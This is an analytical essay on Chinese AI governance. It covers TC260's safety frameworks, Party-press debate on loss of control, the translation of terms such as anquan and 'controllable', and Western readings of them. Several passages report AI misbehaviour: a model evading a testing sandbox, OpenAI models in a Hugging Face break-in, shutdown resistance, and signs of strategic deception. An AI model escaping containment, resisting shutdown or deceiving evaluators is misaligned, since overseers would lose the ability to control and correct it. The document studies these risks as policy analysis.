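| AI ethics review (2026) | Research and development with ethical risks | Asking whether users can guide and intervene in the system; outside review of some highly autonomous systems | Binding, without penalties of its own |
| Agent opinions (May 2026) | Developers and users of agents | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior | Policy direction |
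| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Everyone from developers to users | Safety measures at every stage | Voluntary |

The rules are weakest on the main concern in the preface to version 3.0. If a laboratory trains a powerful model, keeps it from the public and uses it to design the next one, the generative AI measures do not apply, because the laboratory is not offering a public service. An ethics committee might have to review the project, but whether it also needed an outside review would depend on the system's purpose and setting. The laboratory's own staff would be the people most likely to notice a loss of control.

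Reuters points out that China, unlike the American developer Anthropic, has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. Chinese standards do allow companies to commission outside safety assessments, and they envisage outside researchers testing open models.

Testing practice lags behind the framework's text. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at CAC's data and technology center, which helped draft version 3.0, told China Central Television in September 2026 that regular professional tests were still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun, whose institute also worked on the framework, described a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

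Tests of how models behave in isolation matter in China too. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox (an isolated computer environment) from Britain's AI Security Institute. TC260 uses the same word for a regulatory arrangement in which companies can try new products and make mistakes without the usual consequences. It also describes that arrangement as "controllable", in the sense that the regulator controls the risk of an experiment.

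A broader law may eventually fill some of the gaps. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on AI legislation.

### The response to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced models, a measure no Chinese framework contains. Three Anthropic researchers had warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call.

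At first the Chinese press simply reported the warnings. On 10 September, Guangming Online carried a report on the three researchers from the *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper under the *People's Daily*. A former American diplomat translated it on his blog (Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). The *Global Times* later attacked Anthropic's call to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic, and Beijing rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", in the words of The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) explains that Beijing saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

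The suspicion was reasonable, since a pause that held everyone at their current level would leave American companies in the lead, and the United States was already restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. But a company can benefit from its own proposal and still be right about the danger. The accusation of "Cold War" tactics has no bearing on whether models can escape control.

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, saw the main danger differently in an essay of 13 September. He warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. The ministry also warns about weapons, espionage and propaganda. According to Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, it fears that the cheap, varied and apparently human messages AI can produce on an industrial scale could endanger the Party's rule.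 In all these cases people use AI against the Chinese state, and the AI may be working exactly as they want.

Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, concludes that the Party worries above all about its hold on politics, and notes that Chinese technology bosses and leaders had said little about the pace of AI development. The conclusion fits Chen's essay, but it fits TC260's text less well. That text came out the next day, and its examples of shutdown resistance have no obvious connection with politics.

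Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested that Chinese models might not yet be advanced enough for the risks under discussion in the United States to arise. He said Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, but acknowledged the need for balance. This is poor safety advice because it amounts to approaching a danger to see it better. The Kimi K3 incident also suggests that at least some of the risks had already arrived.

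### Arguments within the Party press

Party publications disagreed about loss of control in 2026. In June, *Hongqi Wengao*, a magazine from the publisher of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, carried an essay by Yang Jianlei that describes AI as a tool that extends human abilities and has no consciousness. Yang treats panic about machines replacing humans as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgment. Yang calls for "autonomously controllable" AI out of concern about China's dependence on foreign training chips and software.

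A month later, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Zhong Yan wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that a growing number of people considered loss of control a real risk. Zhong compared the OpenAI models to a student who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's office for the answers. The models were pursuing a narrow goal without malice, and could combine hundreds of small steps into a route their designers never imagined. This answers Yang's point about consciousness, because a system can do something nobody wanted without being conscious.

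Zhong also criticizes American policy for putting too little emphasis on safety, and thinks Europe's strict regulation holds back innovation. Zhong thinks the right response is to govern AI while developing it, and "absolutely not" to refuse to develop or use it. Zhong says leading companies should proceed prudently and give agents clear limits.

A Chinese scientist could still recommend caution about superintelligence in a state newspaper, however. In February, China Daily had published an interview with Zeng Yi, the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, under the headline "Better slow than sorry". Zeng distinguished general AI, which would still be a tool, from superintelligence, which people would regard as a lifelike entity and could not fully understand or control. When an American company made a similar call, it was accused of holding China back.

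The strongest official language came on 16 November. *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) on the online forum LessWrong. The journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took the article as the journal's own view rather than a sign of a change in policy.

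### How high a priority?

The evidence that Chinese leaders take loss of control seriously is better than it was in 2024. Xi has raised human control of AI both in public and with Donald Trump. TC260 has published three frameworks in three years, each more specific about the danger than the last. Its engineers have moved from speculation about self-awareness to behavior that a laboratory can test. The concern also appears in Chinese texts for domestic officials and companies, so it can't be only a message for foreigners, even if Thorbecke is right that the English text of version 3.0 was clearly aimed at them.

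Other evidence points to a lower rank. TC260 calls innovation and development the "first task" (第一要务) of AI governance, but in the same sentence it calls preventing risks the "starting point and end goal", so officials can quote either half. Xinhua reported that in the July 2026 speech, Xi also combined human control with a warning against overstretching national security in AI. That warning was a criticism of American restrictions on technology. The detailed measures against loss of control also remain voluntary, although China has shown with its content rules that it can make companies pass tests before they launch a product.

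A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must show what the chatbot says about the political system, but not whether it can be shut down. The reason may be partly practical, since the authorities have long experience of censorship and nobody yet has a reliable test for deception. But TC260 set pass rates for content within about six months of the generative AI measures taking effect, when tests of chatbots were also crude. If preventing loss of control had the same priority, there would probably be at least a basic shutdown test by now.

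Diplomacy has moved a little faster than regulation. The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 on a channel for reporting AI incidents. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, and the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail. An incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, and only if the other side answers. In 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line.

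Chinese companies are openly pursuing recursive self-improvement, which TC260 says calls for vigilance. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

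## How have the terms been put into English?

Most people outside China read these documents in English. The same Chinese word may be translated as "safety" in one version and "security" in another, and some official English texts differ in substance from their Chinese originals.

### One heading in several versions

The fifth of the 2019 Governance Principles, 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*), is useful for comparing translations because several English versions appeared almost at once. The official version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, 2019), uses "Safety and Controllability". *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), published by the state broadcaster CGTN, uses the same words. *New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019), published by China Daily,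 refers to "the safety and control of AI technologies".

Two outlets that relied on Xinhua used "security", though it is unclear whether Xinhua or the outlets chose the word. Eudora Wang, whose article TechNode republished, writes "security and controllability", and China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles* uses "secure, controllable and reliable". DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) uses "Secure/safe and controllable". The last column of the table is a guess about readers who know no Chinese.

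| English version | Who used it | What a reader would probably infer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and controllability | The committee, Liu | Engineers should prevent accidents and be able to stop the machine |
| Safety and control | Zhang | Somebody, perhaps the government, should be in charge of AI |
| Security and controllability | Wang | AI should withstand hackers and hostile states; anyone who remembers the banking dispute may suspect a rule against foreign products |
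| Secure/safe and controllable | DigiChina | The committee meant both, or the translator couldn't tell |

The text under the heading supports translating *anquan* as both "safe" and "secure". The committee asked for robustness, which matters even if nobody is attacking, and for resistance to interference, which includes tampering. But DigiChina did not use both words every time. It translated the principle's three uses of *anquan* as "secure/safe", "safety/security" and "security", in that order.

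"Controllability", a property of a machine, also differs from "control", which a person or a state has. CSET translated one sentence from Xi's 2018 Politburo speech both ways. In its English version of CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), Xi wants to ensure the "security, reliability, and control of artificial intelligence", which could mean that China should control the technology. In its version of the white paper by CAICT and JD Explore Academy, the same sentence ends with "controllability".

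Even the committee's name affects how a reader understands its principles. The Chinese name means roughly "specialist committee", and DigiChina translates it as "Expert Committee". The official English name, "National Governance Committee", omits "expert" and sounds like a regulator. CGTN went further, calling the committee "the AI branch of the Chinese government".

### Where the official English departs from the Chinese

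The committee's English text is a free translation. Some of the changes only improve the style, but others alter what the committee asked for.

| Chinese text, literally | Committee's English | DigiChina |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable economic, social and ecological development | Support for the UN sustainable development goals | As in the Chinese |
| Eliminate bias and discrimination | Eliminate them "as much as possible" | As in the Chinese |
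| Open and orderly competition | "Open and fair competition" | As in the Chinese |
| Safeguard the *anquan* of society (社会安全) | Ensure "social security" | Safeguard "societal security" |
| Respect humans' rights and interests (人类权益) | Respect "human rights" | Respect "human rights" |
| An international framework, standards and norms | An international framework | As in the Chinese |

"Social security" is a mistranslation. To an English speaker it means pensions and unemployment benefits, for which the Chinese term is 社会保障. English readers will therefore miss the committee's condition about social order.

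Chinese officials like to use "orderly" for markets they supervise, while "fair" suggests protecting small companies against large ones. The committee's English also has "healthy" development where the Chinese has "orderly", so a foreign reader would miss this preference for order.

The line on rights had a longer effect. The usual Chinese term for human rights is 人权, while 权益 is broader and also covers interests. The Chinese text of the foreign ministry's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the 2019 wording exactly, but the English text referred to "the rights and interests of humanity". Someone who compared only the English texts would wrongly conclude that China had dropped human rights from its AI policy in those four years.

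Several of the changes bring the text closer to the language of UN meetings. The committee's English also adds a phrase about engaging "multi-stakeholders" (with a typing error) that is not in the Chinese. But the changes do not all seem intended to impress foreigners. The English omits the call for international standards, which foreign governments might have welcomed, and mentions informing users about risks but not their right to know. It also "strictly" prohibits the theft of personal data, which the Chinese only opposes. Perhaps a scholar used to international conferences wrote the English version quickly. The Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), where the committee member Zeng Yi works, posted the same English text.

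Professional translators worked on Xi's speech of July 2026, and Xinhua used their "secure and controllable" in its English news report. Yet the bilingual text isn't consistent either. Later in the speech, Xi calls for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, which the translators rendered as "safe, secure and controllable", using both English words for *anquan* and leaving out "reliable". They also called AI a "trusted" tool for humanity, which is a weaker standard than "trustworthy".

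A bigger change comes just before this. In Chinese, Xi says that China has always given equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重). In the English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". This turns a balance between two aims into a claim that China is especially careful. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already translated the phrase more exactly in 2023, as "equal emphasis on development and security".

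The difference is subtler in the closing passage on loss of control. The Chinese uses a "the more, the more" construction to say that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. The official English mentions the "staggering speed" of AI and calls for people to "constantly refine" the measures, but it doesn't tie the urgency of doing so to that speed.

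An unofficial translation of the speech by Anthropic's AI model Claude, edited by the newsletter Sinocism, makes different choices. In this version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), the question about algorithms is how to guarantee "safety", where the official English has "security". It also translates 以人为本 as "putting people first".

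### Safety in one document, security in another

In June 2018, DigiChina's *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (2018) included a section headed "Safety, Ethics, and Privacy Issues". Eight months later, DigiChina published *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019), its translation of CAICT's 2018 paper. The paper opens with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and the Asilomar AI Principles, which English speakers would associate with AI safety. DigiChina translates their purpose as making AI "more secure and ethical".

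"Security" was still a defensible choice, because CAICT's definition of AI *anquan* includes using AI for security work, such as detecting network intrusions and monitoring public opinion. An English reader would not expect an "AI safety" paper to cover public opinion monitoring. The title "AI Security" prepares the reader for that half of the paper, though not for its reference to Asimov.

CSET first preferred "security" and later "safety". A translator's note in its English version of the CESI white paper, from about 2020, explains that "security" fits better in most of the paper and is the default in debatable cases. The working group behind that paper belonged to TC260, which in February 2024 published its test for chatbots with its own English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. CSET nonetheless used "safety" in most cases, because of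 the context, and called its translation *Basic Safety Requirements*. CSET's later collection of such texts is titled *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*.

TC260 then made the same switch from "security" to "safety". Seven months after "Basic security requirements", it issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework* and supplied the English text itself. TC260 is still a cybersecurity committee, so it most likely chose "safety" for its foreign audience. Britain had held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, so by 2024 foreign governments were using "safety" to discuss the subject.

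Translating *anquan* as "safety" helps foreigners find Framework 3.0 but stretches the English word. TC260 uses "safety" for *anquan* in every heading of the English table of contents, so the loss of foreign chips appears under "inherent safety risks", although English-speaking engineers would not call an export ban a safety problem. The same table of contents translates 衍生, the word for risks that AI causes indirectly, as "secondary" in one chapter and "derivative" in the next, so even a careful reader could easily mistake one category for two.

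### How the translators explain their choices

DigiChina uses a slash in "secure/safe and controllable" to keep both meanings. In New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019), the project's translators also print the Chinese beside the English so that readers can recognize a set phrase they may have seen in other Chinese rules. They explain that phrases like this one align the pledge with wider trends in Chinese digital governance. Jeffrey Ding, who translated the 2018 standardization paper, now uses a slash too, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

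DigiChina has published longer explanations of phrases with a political history. Its *Indigenous Innovation or Independent Innovation (自主创新, Zìzhǔ Chuàngxīn)* (2022) discusses two rival translations of a slogan about self-reliance.

CSET generally chooses one word and explains it in a note, which makes the English smoother. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary* sets out CSET's practice for more than 15,000 terms. Ben Murphy, the translation manager, makes all the final decisions and lists the preferred translation first, followed by alternatives. He normally uses organizations' own official English names unless he thinks they are misleading, so he changes the Party's "Central Publicity Department" to the "Central Propaganda Department". He warns that many entries are tentative and that Party catchphrases are "notoriously difficult to translate into English,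 even for experts".

Both methods depend on attentive readers. Few people who quote a CSET translation will quote the note, and the slash tends to disappear in summaries. The policy database AGORA lists the 2019 principles under DigiChina's English title, *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, but its summary mentions only "security". AGORA also records that the central government "enacted" the principles, a word that suggests a law.

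The slash in "safety/security" can also mislead, by suggesting that the author meant both things each time. When a Chinese engineer writes about the *anquan* of a robot arm that might crush someone's hand, "safety" is more accurate.

### The round trip of "human-centered"

The 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI from CAICT and JD Explore Academy translated the G20's "human centered" approach as 以人为本. In CSET's English translation of the paper, the G20 is described as "emphasizing the need to be people centered (以人为本)".

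The G20's English text says "human-centered", but CSET's translation of the Chinese sentence describing it says "people centered". CSET could have restored the original wording, but it kept the familiar Party phrase that a Chinese reader would have seen. An attentive reader can work this out from the Chinese characters in brackets, but anyone who skips them may think the G20 had adopted a Chinese slogan.

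Chinese institutions use both "people-centered" and "human-centered" in English. The official English version of Xi's 2026 speech has "people-centered". Two months earlier, the World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led organization, had described TC260's ethics guidelines as "human-centered". Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), an article on Framework 2.0, also uses "human-centered". New America's version of the industry pledge has "human-oriented". A change from "human" to "people" therefore probably reflects translators' habits rather than a political signal.

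At least one Chinese drafter saw a difference, though. According to Liu, Zeng told CGTN in 2019 that many companies were developing "human-centric" approaches but that China would like to promote harmony between humans and ecology. Zeng seems to have understood the English word as placing humans above nature. The Governance Principles he had just helped write do not contain 以人为本.

"Trustworthy AI" was easier to put into English. The Chinese term had no long history as a Party slogan, so it had fewer associations. An expert quoted by China Daily described Framework 2.0 as a response to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI".

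### Did translation cause the misunderstandings?

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), by ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues including Zeng, argues that misunderstanding is a serious obstacle to cooperation with China. The paper, which drew on a workshop with British, Chinese and Japanese academics, argues that people usually underestimate how much misunderstandings undermine trust compared with fundamental disagreements. It cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2017 observation that Chinese researchers can usually read English, while few English speakers can read Chinese.

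In most of their examples, people repeated a simple story or never saw the Chinese source, rather than being misled by a bad translation. Western writers described China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen, when it was a patchwork of separate schemes. Widely reported American figures for Chinese public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. A book on AI strategy by the technology company Tencent, with long discussions of ethics, got little attention in English. The evidence for a shortage of translations is stronger than the evidence that poor word choices in translation caused harm.

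*Global AI Ethics* (2019) describes a mistranslation that caused harm in 2017, when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". In its second example, the translation was not exactly wrong but still changed what people did. Facebook's "like" button in Brazil uses a word closer to "enjoy", and people did not want to "enjoy" bad news about indigenous land, which made it harder for activists to spread their message.

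If a term in a Chinese AI document confuses English readers but would not confuse a careful reader of the original, the translation is at fault. Such a reader would not take 社会安全 ("social security") to mean pensions. "Autonomously controllable" (自主可控) chips are a similar case. In writing about AI, "autonomous" usually describes a machine that acts by itself, but the Chinese word refers to a country that does not depend on others. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* avoids the problem by using "independent and controllable".

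In the State Council's 2017 plan, China promises to study "robot alienation", in the English translation that ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues quote. The English word suggests loneliness, but Chinese Marxists use the original term, 异化, for a process in which the things people make turn against them. The phrase is too short to be sure, but the State Council may have meant robots that stop serving their makers. That would make it an early official hint of the worry about loss of control.

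The Chinese term for "controllable", 可控, is itself ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS writes that the "control" in 可控 may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A better translation would not remove this ambiguity. In the banking dispute, IBM could not have learned from the translation "safe and controllable" whether it had to hand over its source code. A better adjective would also not settle whether 以人为本 refers to individuals or to the population.

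*Anquan* falls between these cases. Chinese readers and English translators can usually tell from context whether the danger is a faulty brake or a foreign spy. Titles and slogans are harder to translate because they provide little context, and English still requires a choice between "safety" and "security". English speakers also disagree about the two words. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that "AI safety" and "AI security" remain fuzzy terms around the world.

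In defence of vague wording, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that countries can agree on practical rules for different reasons, as different religions have supported the same human rights. They discuss the philosopher Wong's fear that norms shared in this way may become too "thin" to mean anything, and reply that a rule is sturdier if several value systems support it. That reply works for a rule with definite content, such as a ban on a particular weapon, but less well for "secure and controllable", because two governments might sign the same sentence and disagree about who should have control.

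The choice of translation affected their own paper. To show that China was open to cooperation, they quoted the Governance Principles in DigiChina's English, including the call for an international "framework, standards, and norms". The committee's official English leaves out the standards and norms.

They recommend publishing key documents in several languages. Some of this work has begun in China, where CISS, a center at Tsinghua University, published *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). But translations are often slow to appear. Although DigiChina translated the Governance Principles on the day they came out, CSET took five weeks to translate the 2024 chatbot test and fifteen months to translate China's July 2024 guidelines on how to write AI standards. CSET adds that the Chinese standards body now often waits months to release the full text of a new standard,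 so translators may not be able to start until then.

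## How have Western readers interpreted the terms?

Western readers have interpreted China's official AI vocabulary in five main ways. Some read it as code for favoring Chinese companies, and some as ethical language that disguises surveillance. Others see it as a local version of international norms, as evidence that Beijing fears losing control of AI, or as an attempt to set global rules. Each view became more common when events made it seem urgent, and people with different views had often read different documents.

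### The trade war and "code words"

During the banking dispute, foreign companies already suspected that "secure and controllable" meant "Chinese-made". CSIS made the fullest case for this view in 2018, during a trade war. That March the US Trade Representative had published a report on Chinese trade practices that cited Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan for self-sufficiency in advanced industries, 116 times.

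CSIS's best argument is that some officially voluntary standards are compulsory in practice. A company can ignore such a standard until a government buyer makes it a condition, a customer asks for the certificate, or an inspector uses it as a checklist. The voluntary label also helps Beijing abroad, because China must disclose compulsory standards to the World Trade Organization. In 2017 China downgraded more than 1,000 compulsory standards to recommendations. CSIS found the term "secure and controllable" in rules well beyond banking, including those on medical devices. It also found that evaluators could score a supplier's "market credibility and reputation", which nobody had defined.

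Some of the evidence is weaker. CSIS thought it "telling" that China named 22 organizations to test network equipment within days of an American tariff announcement in June 2018. But China had published its catalogue of equipment that needed testing a year earlier, so it had to name the testers at some point. CSIS also predicted that Beijing would use cybersecurity reviews to punish American companies. That arguably happened in May 2023, when CAC told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying memory chips from the American company Micron. But that decision came from a separate review system, which CSIS had called a "black box" because it had no published criteria.

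Protectionism explains the purchasing rules quite well, but it explains much less about the State Council's 2017 worries over jobs and social ethics or TC260's concern about a model that disables its own shutdown script.

### What the press noticed in 2019

When BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019, foreign writers compared the principles with what they knew about Chinese policing. *MIT Technology Review* called them "remarkably similar" to Western frameworks, quoted the line on privacy and freedom, and suggested that Beijing might be willing to rethink how it used AI. The article survives in part as Finadium's *Beijing’s AI ethics move signals openness to dialogue*. The investor Kai-Fu Lee told the magazine that a World Economic Forum group had noticed the same similarity, and that it "makes us quite optimistic".

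The law firm CMS wrote on 5 June that the talk of privacy and freedom would be easy to dismiss as disingenuous, given the government's record on surveillance, but it was encouraged that Chinese policy circles would discuss such issues openly. *China develops ethical guidelines for AI use*, on the website of the German trade fair Hannover Messe, described the text as basically in line with Western values, but so general that people could interpret it in quite different ways.

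TechNode was harsher, finding the principles "hard to take seriously" even though it believed the drafters had probably acted in good faith. It cited, among other things, a 2018 paper on models that identify a person's ethnicity, partly funded by China's national science foundation, and the 1,100 facial recognition cameras in Alibaba's smart-city system in Shanghai. Alibaba belonged to the industry alliance that had just endorsed the principles.

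TechNode also noticed the clause on AGI and superintelligence, and gave the drafters credit for it. The surviving part of the *MIT Technology Review* article does not mention the clause, and CMS and Hannover Messe concentrated on rights and surveillance. On GreaterWrong, a site that carries discussions of AI safety, a reader of Xinhua's report clarified that "Beijing" in the headline meant a group of institutes and companies, not the national government. Surveillance understandably drew more interest than superintelligence, since cameras were already on the streets and superintelligence did not exist.

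### Ethics as cover for surveillance

The critics' case grew stronger that October, when Washington put 28 Chinese organizations on a trade blacklist over suspected involvement in human rights abuses in Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. According to CSET's *Chinese Reaction to Fall 2019 U.S. AI-Related Initiatives*, most of the 28 were government bodies in the region, but several were surveillance and security companies. One of these companies was Megvii. Four months earlier, someone from Megvii had sat on the science ministry's committee when it called for respect for people's rights in the Governance Principles.

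In *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), the German research institute MERICS gave a more careful explanation. It argued that every country has a gap between its AI principles and its practice, but that China's is wider because the Party wants AI to serve its own way of governing. This gap can exist without anyone having lied, because many different bodies are involved in Chinese AI, and the surveillance cameras were mostly not bought by the people who wrote about dignity.

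The argument is weakest in its use of the word "cover," which implies that somebody meant to hide the surveillance behind the ethics. The government makes no secret of its big camera programs, Skynet and Sharp Eyes. In 2017, two years before the principles, the State Council published an AI plan that recommended using AI to maintain social stability. A government that wanted to conceal that purpose would hardly have done so.

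Some critics go further and discount Chinese law as well. *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), testimony from the American defense think tank CNAS, argues that China has "rule by law". On this view, the Party uses law to govern but stands above it, so a privacy statute does not really limit what the police may do. That may be right, but no Chinese text, however good, could persuade someone who holds this view. They would have to look at how officials behave.

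### Convergence with foreign norms

In 2021 Matt Sheehan, then at the think tank MacroPolo, noted that the white paper by CAICT and JD closely matched foreign definitions of trustworthy AI, but he was more interested in how the match came about. One section of the white paper, "The Whole World Attaches Great Importance to Trustworthy AI", reviews dozens of foreign initiatives. Sheehan concluded that Chinese policy advisers follow debates abroad and absorb some of the ideas, so Americans who argue about surveillance or privacy at home may influence China more than those who criticize it directly. He did not expect this influence to stop the worst abuses.

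The case against convergence is based mostly on omissions from the Chinese texts. CAICT and JD left out the OECD's requirement to respect human rights. TC260 also later counted politically forbidden answers as safety failures, which no OECD text does.

Academics have compared the documents more systematically, though often without quantitative analysis. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) examines a wide range of Chinese policy documents and analyzes the ethical debates together with the areas in which China was investing. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union*, by much the same team, compares what each side wanted from AI, how it promoted the technology and whom its policies should benefit. It finds that China mainly pursued innovation and, more recently, "common prosperity", while the EU emphasized fundamental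 rights.

In *Artificial Intelligence with American Values and Chinese Characteristics*, Hine and Floridi used language-processing software to count words in policy documents from three American administrations and from national and local governments in China, many available only in Chinese. "Innovation" stood out in the Chinese documents. The finding is useful, but Chinese officials put the word in nearly every economic document, so its frequency may reflect official style more than views on AI. Hine and Floridi saw large obstacles to cooperation but some room for dialogue.

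Danit Gal, writing for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found that Chinese AI principles align with international ones but add "human-machine harmony". A checklist can show whether such an idea is present, but not what it would make anyone do.

Suppose a researcher checks a Chinese and a European text for ten principles and finds nine of them in both. "Privacy" might restrain the police in the European text but only companies in the Chinese one. "Accountability" might mean that a judge can overrule an official, or that an official can fine a company. If four of the nine shared words differ in this way, the texts agree on only five principles. A researcher who matches headings can also miss agreement. The Chinese industry pledge of 2019 put human takeover of a system under "secure and controllable", where a European would have written "human oversight".

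### Shared concern about catastrophic risk

Before 2023, few foreigners searched Chinese documents for signs of concern about catastrophic AI. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made very capable AI easier to imagine, and a year later China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization that publishes English reports on AI safety in China, has been among the main advocates of taking Chinese concern seriously. Its staff read the Chinese sources directly, but because it works to promote cooperation, it also has a reason to stress common ground.

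The most detailed argument came from Sheehan and Singer in October 2025, after TC260 published version 2.0 of its framework. They pointed to practical measures, such as using "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations and excluding sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training. TC260 listed human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Chinese readers that one of the framework's most important changes was to bring existential risks into policy considerations.

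Sheehan and Singer also had reasons to expect results. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labeling AI-generated content, were in force by the time Sheehan and Singer wrote. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a standard for grading risks. In another sign of interest, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models for seven kinds of frontier risk in July 2025. It found biological and chemical dangers in most of them and warning signs of strategic deception in several.

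But the first standards dealt with labels, not runaway AI. Sheehan and Singer noted that the framework covers nearly thirty risks, that control of political content had driven China's binding rules so far, and that Beijing gave development more weight than risk. They also described the fear as one of AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". An American researcher and a Chinese official could therefore fear the same event for partly different reasons. They might still agree on how to prevent it, at least until they had to decide who should have control.

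### A bid for influence over global rules

Roberts and colleagues note that the State Council's 2017 plan publicly set the aim of making China a driving force in defining ethical norms and standards for AI. In 2019 TechNode described AI ethics as an area in which China could set the global agenda, and said the world should welcome this. It compared AI to carbon emissions, where no norm works without China's participation.

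By 2023, views in Washington were much more negative. CNAS told a congressional commission that China had held seminars on internet and information policy with officials from more than thirty countries. Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam had introduced restrictive media and cybersecurity laws soon after such contacts. Documents leaked in 2019 from the UN's telecommunications agency showed delegates considering facial recognition rules that included storing a person's race in a database.

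The order of events does not prove that the seminars caused the laws. CNAS itself describes many authoritarian governments as "all too eager" to learn from China, and a president may decide to silence newspapers before seeking Chinese training. Most of this evidence is also about cameras and internet law, so it doesn't show that a government adopts Chinese censorship by endorsing "people-centered" AI.

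Large countries also normally want to influence the rules. *2028* (2026), a paper by the American developer Anthropic, argues that democracies should shape the norms for AI. A bid for influence explains why Beijing publishes its principles in English and promotes them at the UN, but not what the words mean. People can promote a rule abroad because they believe in it, because it suits them, or both.

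### Different documents, different conclusions

Carnegie Endowment (2022) listed three Chinese approaches to AI governance in a table: CAC's rules on algorithms and public opinion, CAICT's tools for testing trustworthy AI, and the science ministry's work on ethics principles and review boards. Readers would expect censorship if they knew only CAC's rules, or quality control if they knew only CAICT's white paper. Sheehan stressed convergence after reading CAICT in 2021 and catastrophic risk after reading TC260 in 2025, without contradicting himself.

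The table lists the texts behind each view and something that would count against it. The last two columns are inferences.

| View | Main texts behind it | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for favoring domestic firms | Banking rules; TC260's standards for processors and software | Foreign products regularly outscoring Chinese ones in "secure and controllable" evaluations | Hard to check, since customers rarely publish scores |
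| Cover for surveillance | The 2019 principles, read beside reports from Xinjiang | An ethics committee or court using the principles to stop a police system | No known case |
| Convergence with OECD-style norms | CAICT and JD's white paper | Chinese and foreign testers repeatedly reaching opposite verdicts on the same product | Likely for chatbots that discuss Chinese politics, less so for driverless cars |
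| Shared concern about catastrophe | TC260's frameworks; Xi's 2026 speech | Regulators learning that a model resists shutdown and letting its maker release it anyway | Unclear, since no rule requires a shutdown test |
| Bid for global influence | The 2017 plan; the Global AI Governance Initiative | China accepting foreign rules that restrict its own government | Partial: it accepted others' human rights wording at the G20 and UN, but nothing binding |

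Some Western readers disagree about the same text, so more reading would not settle every dispute. *MIT Technology Review* saw an opening in the Beijing AI Principles, while TechNode saw a list of pleasant sentiments. They disagreed about how much the principles can reveal about the Chinese government, which did not write them.

Readers disagree about whom TC260's framework is for. Sheehan and Singer judged that version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. TC260 released it during China's Cybersecurity Week rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke thought the English text of version 3.0 was clearly for foreigners. Both readings could be right, since an agency can translate a document for foreign readers even if it wrote the original for domestic use.

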